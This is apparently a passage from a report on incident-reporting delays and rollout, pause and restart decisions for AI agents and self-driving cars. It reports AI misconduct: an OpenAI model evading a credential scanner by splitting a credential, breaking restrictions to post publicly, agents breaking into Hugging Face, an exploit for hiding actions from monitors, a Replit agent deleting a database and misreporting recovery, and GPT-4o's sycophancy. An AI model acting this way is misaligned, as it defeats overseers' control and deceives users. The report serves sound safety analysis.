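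The opposite mistake is likely when the developer installs a fix and restarts the rollout. Suppose it restarts in week 9 and the fix does nothing. At 100,000 tasks a week, the developer has a 67% chance of receiving no reports in the first week. Even at 800,000 tasks, it receives only 3.2 reports on average that week, 80% fewer than the peak of 16.4, and could easily credit the fix for the drop. It should instead compare reports on tasks of the same age. The tasks from week 4 had also produced 3.2 reports by the end of their first week, so this comparison would show no improvement.

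If the developer restarts at 100,000 tasks a week and the fix doesn't work, the chance of seeing no reports falls to 14% after two weeks and below 1% after three. If the developer restarts before all the reports about the old version have arrived, it can also blame a working fix for incidents that the old version caused.

### Repeated stopping and restarting

A developer that reacts to weekly report counts can end up switching a system off and on indefinitely. Suppose the developer runs the invented agent at 800,000 tasks after any week with fewer than 10 reports, and switches it off after any week with 10 or more. The agent never changes, and its true rate stays at 40 per million.

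| Week | Agent | Average new reports | Decision for the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | On | 11.2 | Switch off |
| 5 | Off | 16.4 | Stay off |
| 6 | Off | 13.6 | Stay off |
| 7 | Off | 8.0 | Restart |
| 8 | On | 6.4 | Stay on |
| 9 | On | 12.8 | Switch off |
| 10 | Off | 19.2 | Stay off |
| 11 | Off | 16.0 | Stay off |
| 12 | Off | 9.6 | Restart |

From week 8 the pattern repeats every five weeks, with two weeks on and three weeks off. Each restart causes 64 incidents on average. The developer always restarts because reports of earlier incidents have stopped coming in, and always stops because of incidents from a week or more earlier, so its decisions depend little on the agent's actual risk.

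The best remedy is to base decisions on when incidents occurred. At the end of week 7, a developer that divides its roughly 57 reports by its effective exposure of 1.42 million tasks still gets a rate of 40 incidents per million tasks, so it keeps the agent off.

Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting also help. A single threshold can stop an acceptable agent by chance. An agent with a rate of 10 per million, running steadily at 800,000 tasks a week, would average 8 reports a week but reach 10 in about 28% of weeks. Raising the stopping threshold to 16 would reduce this to fewer than 1% of weeks, but it would let the dangerous agent run for one more week, so the developer has to choose which error it minds more. Lowering the restarting threshold to 4 makes the developer wait until the old reports have nearly stopped. But if the stopping threshold stays at 10, the dangerous agent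 still repeatedly stops and restarts, with four weeks off instead of three, because a lack of old reports doesn't show that anyone has fixed the agent.

A minimum holding time deals with this if it applies to a small stage. The developer could restart at 100,000 tasks a week and stay at that level for at least three weeks, whatever the early reports show. If the fix had failed, the developer would almost certainly have reports by the end of the third week, after about 12 incidents instead of 64. The minimum should restrict only expansion and restarting, so the developer can still stop at any time.

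*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a similar decision for a single project. A supervisor chooses how urgently to take control from an autonomous AI agent and when to hand it back, and pays a fee for each handover. Each incident makes further ones more likely for a time. A decision policy trained on simulated projects did better overall than permanent human or permanent AI control. Raising the fee reduced switching but also tended to keep the project in its starting mode, so the human spent less time in charge when the AI agent started in control. A holding time that also applied to stops would have the same drawback.

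The model assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with a delay, incidents could accumulate before the supervisor takes over, and steady supervision may be worth more. They add that the supervisor might need a running estimate of undetected incidents, but they leave all of this out of their analysis. In one simulated run, the policy handed control back more readily during quiet spells, which is sensible when an absence of reports means an absence of incidents. If reports arrived weeks late, the same behavior would lead to the cycle in the table. Yan and colleagues also note that their switching mechanism isn't an emergency stop, and that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

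OpenAI faced a similar problem in development when it paused training of its most advanced models, and its approach shows another way to decide when to restart. In August 2026 it described a two-week pause, after which its largest planned run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the second pause in three months, and Business Day reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

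Before ending the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments, instead of relying on a period without reported incidents. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which staff fixed. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Searching for failures is much faster than waiting for reports of them, though it finds only the failures that the searchers think to try. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but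 the two organisations had not verified the fixes. If a flaw like that remained, a lack of reported incidents after a restart would be very weak evidence of safety.

### Three cases and the signals behind them

| Case | Fault began | Signal that led to action | Action | Time from fault to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | 3 to 4 days |
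| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Increasing user complaints | Fix on 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude produces stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Increasing user complaints | Rollback on 2 September | 8 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model breaks its restrictions | No date given | Unwanted actions during monitored internal use | Pause, then limited access again by July 2026 | Unknown |

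In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff completed the rollout on a Friday, monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they expected. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and, by the company's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

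Before the launch, some expert testers had also told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because it had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Users' approval was a poor signal here, because sycophantic replies can please people, and OpenAI had also used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. The company has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good, so it now needs less evidence to stop one.

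An update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports on an October 2026 update to the free version of ChatGPT that aimed to make replies shorter and less flattering. The updated version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. A developer that tracked only complaints about flattery would have counted the update as a success.

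**Claude, August and September 2025.** Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse. They did not cause incidents in the sense used here, but staff faced the same difficulty with slow and ambiguous reports. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share of requests affected had grown twentyfold without a new release, so no rollout gate applied.

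Users had complained since early August, but staff couldn't distinguish those complaints from the usual mixture of feedback. If, hypothetically, 1% of ordinary answers and 10% of faulty ones drew a complaint, a fault in 0.8% of answers would raise the overall complaint rate only from 1% to 1.07%. A fault in 16% of answers would raise it to 2.4%, which is hard to miss. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a standard change.

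Other problems made the cause harder to find. Two more faults had appeared on 25 and 26 August, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some customers had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic says that its tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Engineers might have found the routing error while it was still small by recording which server handled each request and comparing complaint rates between servers.

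The routing fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September, six weeks after the error began. Anthropic reversed the other changes one at a time as it traced them. The third fault was a compiler error that affected which words Claude produced. Anthropic rolled back the change behind it for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. The stopping rule supports that decision, since the chance of a fault was modest but undoing the change did users little harm.

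**OpenAI's long-running model, 2026.** OpenAI paused an internal model that was good at working on a problem for hours or days and used the same persistence to get around restrictions. In one case, after a scanner blocked its attempt to use a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

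Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed actions to be low severity. OpenAI cautions that a replayed session may not go wrong in the same way twice, so a clean replay is weaker evidence than it seems. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted them to try to reduce false alarms and interrupt users less often.

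On 20 July 2026 the company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. That day it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face nine days earlier during a security evaluation, so it could go more than a week without knowing of a serious incident.

### What a pause can't undo

A developer can't recall published weights. If the developer in the invented example had released its agent's weights at the end of week 4, and people had kept using the agent for 800,000 tasks a week, the agent would cause about 32 incidents a week, or nearly 1,700 in a year. The developer would also find the problem much harder to measure, because it couldn't count the tasks and users would have little reason to report incidents to it. The stopping rule compares the consequences of a single week, which makes sense only while the developer can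 decide again a week later. Before publishing weights, a developer should count all the harm that could follow and wait until nearly all the incident reports on the hosted version have arrived.

Leaked weights can also cause damage at other companies. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, people use one company's leaked model to develop attacks that get past the filters on a second company's more capable model. The second company can't patch its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model completely.

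Rolling back a model also may not undo the effects of what it has already done. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions and posted its solution to a public contest on GitHub, although staff had told it to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on it. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. This did little harm, but a leaked password or medical records could have spread the same way.

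Rolling back GPT-4o couldn't undo the advice it had already given. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Some losses that look permanent can be repaired, though. Yan and colleagues mention a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a live database against instructions and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. After a halt, a developer should therefore check for itself what it can restore.

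Delaying an action can make it reversible. An agent's emails could wait in a queue for an hour, its deletions could go to an archive for 30 days, and its payments above a certain amount could need a person's approval. The developer can then cancel actions still in the queue when it pauses the agent. An hour's wait won't be enough for incidents that take weeks to surface, so the developer will have to decide which kinds of action the agent may take before the reports are in.

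## Self-driving cars, where crashes and miles must be reported

Self-driving cars have better public data on incident rates than any other kind of AI system. US regulators require companies to report crashes, California also requires them to report miles, and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes its own rates every quarter. Crashes are easier to find than a chatbot's mistakes because they leave damage and the cars' sensors record them. Most of the delay in the data therefore comes from reporting deadlines, corrections and publication.

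### Reporting rules and their clocks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers about 110 companies that make or operate self-driving cars or cars with driver assistance, meaning systems that steer and control speed while a person stays responsible. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current version, in force since June 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles replaced its own reporting rules in April 2026, as its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes.

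| Rule | Crashes covered | Deadline | Clock starts | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, severe crashes | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag, a struck pedestrian or cyclist; for self-driving cars also a tow-away | 5 days | Company receives notice | Not collected |
| Federal order, minor crashes of self-driving cars | Other property damage, with exceptions for small damage | 15th of the next month | Company receives notice | Not collected |
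| California until April 2026 | Any damage, injury or death, for cars on testing permits | 10 days | Collision | Yearly |
| California since 28 April 2026 | In line with the federal order | 5 days or monthly | As in the federal order | Monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service |

The ten-day limit in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* ran from the collision, so it covered the whole delay, including any time before the company knew. The federal deadline runs only from when the company learns of the crash. This difference matters little for robotaxi fleets, whose operators normally learn of a crash at once, but more for cars with driver assistance, most of which are privately owned. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with poor data links may hear of a crash late or not at all.

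The federal definition of notice includes any information from any source, such as a customer's complaint or a news story, whether or not the company has verified it. NHTSA rejected a verification step because it would slow the reports down, so some first reports are incomplete. NHTSA expects that companies will update about 4% of their five-day reports on self-driving cars and 9% of those on driver assistance, but it doesn't require them to look for further details.

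NHTSA publishes the reports monthly. On 27 June 2026, its public file still ended at 15 May. A severe crash on 1 May should have been in the file, because the report was due within five days. A minor crash on the same day could still have been missing 57 days later, because the company had until 15 June to report it. An outsider therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of crash of how complete the file is after a given time. The file keeps the date of the first report when a company sends an update, so reporting delays can be estimated. However, the public version gives only months and years.

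NHTSA has also declined to collect miles or near misses, so anyone calculating a crash rate needs mileage from another source. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

### Permits in stages, and the Cruise suspension

California expands self-driving services through permits. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, a company tests with a safety driver first, then without one. A further permit allows commercial use, and the state's utilities commission decides separately whether the company may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours.

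On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed regulators the next day ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports.

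Regulators knew of the crash within a day, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. They didn't know what made it so serious, and the DMV waited 11 days for the footage.

Besides suspending a company, California's DMV can now restrict its fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV also collects data that arrives sooner than crash totals. Companies in testing report hard braking every month, and since July 2026 they have had to pass on police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review.

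The federal government adopted its own staged approach in July 2026 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* reports that NHTSA exempted Zoox's car from parts of eight safety standards and can expand Zoox's permitted operations as the technology matures. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports a cap of 2,500 cars a year for two years. Neither account mentions a crash rate Zoox must stay below, so the decision to expand operations appears to rest on regulators' judgement.

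### Waymo's crash rates and how old they are

Waymo publishes crash rates for driving without a person at the wheel. The delays below run from the last day covered by the data to the publication date or the earliest press report, so Waymo may have published some updates a few days sooner.

| Data through | Public by | Delay in days | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 77 | 127 million |
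| December 2025 | 20 March 2026 | 79 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | 24 June 2026 | 85 | 220.6 million |
| June 2026 | 26 September 2026 | 88 | 271.3 million |

The first two rows come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026). Part of the delay comes from waiting for official data, since Waymo's release notes (2025) link its June 2025 update to a federal crash file.

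Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate, counting only chance variation, is 0.58 to 0.78, which is narrow compared with the gap between the two rates.

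Crashes with serious injuries or deaths are much rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's figures through March also imply three crashes, so the improvement from 94% to 95% over the next quarter seems to come from adding 50 million miles with no new serious crash. At Waymo's earlier crash rate, a quarter with no serious crashes would happen about half the time.

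Reporting delay has little effect on these totals because Waymo publishes each update after the deadlines for reporting even minor crashes have passed. If Waymo had instead divided the crashes known on 30 June by its miles to that date, a 45-day delay for every crash would have lowered the measured rate by only about 10%, because its total miles grew by 23% in the quarter. By comparison, reporting delay lowers the measured rate by 69% in the invented rollout, which doubles every week. With the 45-day delay, Waymo's measured rate for the latest quarter alone would have been about half its true value, because 45 days is half a quarter.

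The published rate is accurate but old. In the 88 days before the June figures came out, the cars drove roughly 49 million more miles, about 15% of the new total. Growth was faster earlier. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, so ridership doubled about every five months. Weekly rides had passed 500,000 by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

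Independent confirmation takes even longer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024 and published its results on 23 July 2026, almost 19 months after the last of those miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. By the time the study was published, Waymo had driven more than five times as many miles as it covered. The institute's president, David Harkey, told reporters that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

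Waymo's comparison depends on how it estimates human crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that Waymo adjusts police data for location and road type and leaves out freeways, but can't adjust for some factors, such as time of day. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to between 2.6 and 2.9 per million miles, depending on how Waymo applies it, which is still about four times Waymo's rate.

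Differences between cities are a more serious concern for an expansion. Clubic counts 15 cities with Waymo service, but the published rates cover five metropolitan areas. In the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, even though its overall rate was much lower than theirs. Rates from Phoenix and San Francisco can't establish how the cars will perform in Madrid, where Waymo plans to start service in 2027.

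Crash rates also leave out other harms. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders", including cars that blocked ambulances. A company could meet a limit on crashes every quarter while such interference became more common.

### Tesla's first robotaxi miles

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could intervene, and widened the service area within weeks. In October it told investors that the Austin cars had driven more than a quarter of a million miles. Even with no injury crashes, that distance could rule out only injury-crash rates above about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. That was too few miles to show whether the cars were safer than people. Any rate from those miles would also describe the car and the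 employee together, because the employee may have prevented some crashes.

Outsiders had less information. The federal file listed Tesla's crashes but not the miles its cars drove. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld its written accounts in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether a robotaxi was hit from behind while stopped or drove into something.

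### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

On US roads in 2023, 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *E* million miles would be exp(−0.0126*E*), by the same formula as for a rollout with no reports. That chance falls to 5% at 238 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, and farther if there were any deaths.

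| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers | Quarters at 50 million miles each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million | 5 |
| 1 | 377 million | 8 |
| 2 | 500 million | 10 |
| 3 | 615 million | 13 |

Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough if nobody had died, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person. With one death, Waymo needs 377 million miles, which it would reach around the end of 2026 at its current pace. Clubic says Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

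The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts each death once, whereas Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, regardless of fault.

These distances are the minimum. A fleet whose true death rate is 80% below the human one has about an 87% chance of passing, which requires two deaths or fewer in 500 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate needs about 1.6 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all. A fleet with a rate 20% below the human one needs more than 11 billion miles, or nearly 60 years at Waymo's current pace. The software would change many times in that period, so most of the evidence would come from versions no longer on the road. Serious injuries are therefore a more practical measure for a gate, although a system could in principle reduce injuries without reducing deaths by the same proportion.

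### The AI Incident Database against California's records

For most AI systems, no regulator collects data on failures, and outsiders rely on public databases. Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how much such a database can reveal. They took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, and compared the monthly counts with the collisions that companies had to report to the California DMV. The reports came an average of 170 days after the incidents. Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

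The database's monthly counts should rise and fall with the DMV's if it tracks real crashes, but the correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Abraham and colleagues then shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction, in case the press reported crashes late. The correlation was highest, at 0.20, when the database trailed the DMV by two months, but no shift gave a statistically significant result. Even if the two-month lag is real, one series would account for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

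They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare and controlled ones, using the level and trend of each series. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

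After Cruise's suspension, its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the risk measured from the database rose in the six months after the suspension, because the suspension attracted press coverage. A regulator who looked only at the database could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that delay wasn't the main cause of the mismatch. Their shifting test is weak evidence for this because it moves every incident by the same number of months, while real delays ranged from days to years. A better reason to accept the conclusion is that they appear to have sorted incidents by the date of the incident, using a copy of the database from October 2025, more than seven months after the comparison ended. Most of the late reports had probably arrived by then.

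The more likely explanation is that the database misses most minor crashes, because journalists don't cover them. It had at most four incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. Some of the mismatch also arises because the database's 75 incidents include Tesla cars under human supervision and events outside California. Of the three incidents it rates as most serious, one involves the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another concerns claims about how Tesla described its driver assistance. Removing such cases would have made the test fairer, but probably wouldn't have produced a strong correlation, since even fewer incidents would have remained.

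For a gate, the study means that no nowcast can turn press reports into an incident rate, because the press never covers most crashes.

The study's other case covers 296 deepfake incidents. For those after 2021, the median reporting delay was one day, but the average was 17 days because a few took far longer. About 98% reached the database within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected the last four months of data and multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

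Some correction was reasonable, because the latest month can be incomplete even when the median reporting delay is short, but a factor of five looks too high. If half of all incidents are reported within a day, at least about half of a month's incidents should be in the database shortly after the month ends, so the multiplier shouldn't be much more than two. The study describes five as a cap, so the factor used may have been lower. If a team multiplied three reports by five, the correction alone could lead it to announce a surge in incidents.

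Deepfakes had no equivalent of miles either. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars (user bookmarks) that eight deepfake programs had on the software site GitHub, and halved each star's value every two years. This may track the tools' popularity, but it can't measure how many deepfakes people make.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

Several of the crash rules would work for AI incidents with few changes. If the reporting deadline ran from an unverified allegation, companies would have less room to delay than under the RAISE Act, where it runs from the company's own finding. Regulators could also keep the first report's date when a company updates it. But an AI regulator that copied only the federal order would collect incident reports without any measure of use. To calculate an incident rate, it would also need regular reports of use, like the mileage reports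 California requires.

The difference between robotaxis and driver assistance also has a parallel among AI developers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is like a robotaxi operator, because it holds the records and can search them. One that has published its model's weights is more like a carmaker whose customers drive their own cars, and may learn of a failure only if somebody complains. Even a developer that holds the records has no equivalent of a crash sensor to alert it when an agent enters the wrong computer system, which is why the AI cases of 2026 took weeks or months to find.

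Miles are the hardest part of this reporting to copy for other AI systems. Although one mile on a city street is roughly as risky as another, Waymo still has to adjust for location and road type. Even then, the result depends on the unit. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, so crashes per ride can rise while crashes per mile stay the same.

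AI agents' tasks vary far more in risk than the miles cars drive. Suppose an agent causes 10 incidents per million tasks when it reads documents and 200 per million when it makes payments. If payments are 2% of its tasks, its overall rate is about 14 per million, under a limit of 20. If customers raise the share of payments to 10%, the rate becomes 29 and exceeds the limit, although the agent is no worse at either task.

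The developer can deal with this by calculating a separate rate for each type of task or level of permission, as Waymo does for each city, but this requires much more use. An agent that makes payments in 2% of its tasks needs 7.5 million effective tasks to reach 150,000 payments, the number that would put the incident rate for payments under the limit if no incidents were reported.
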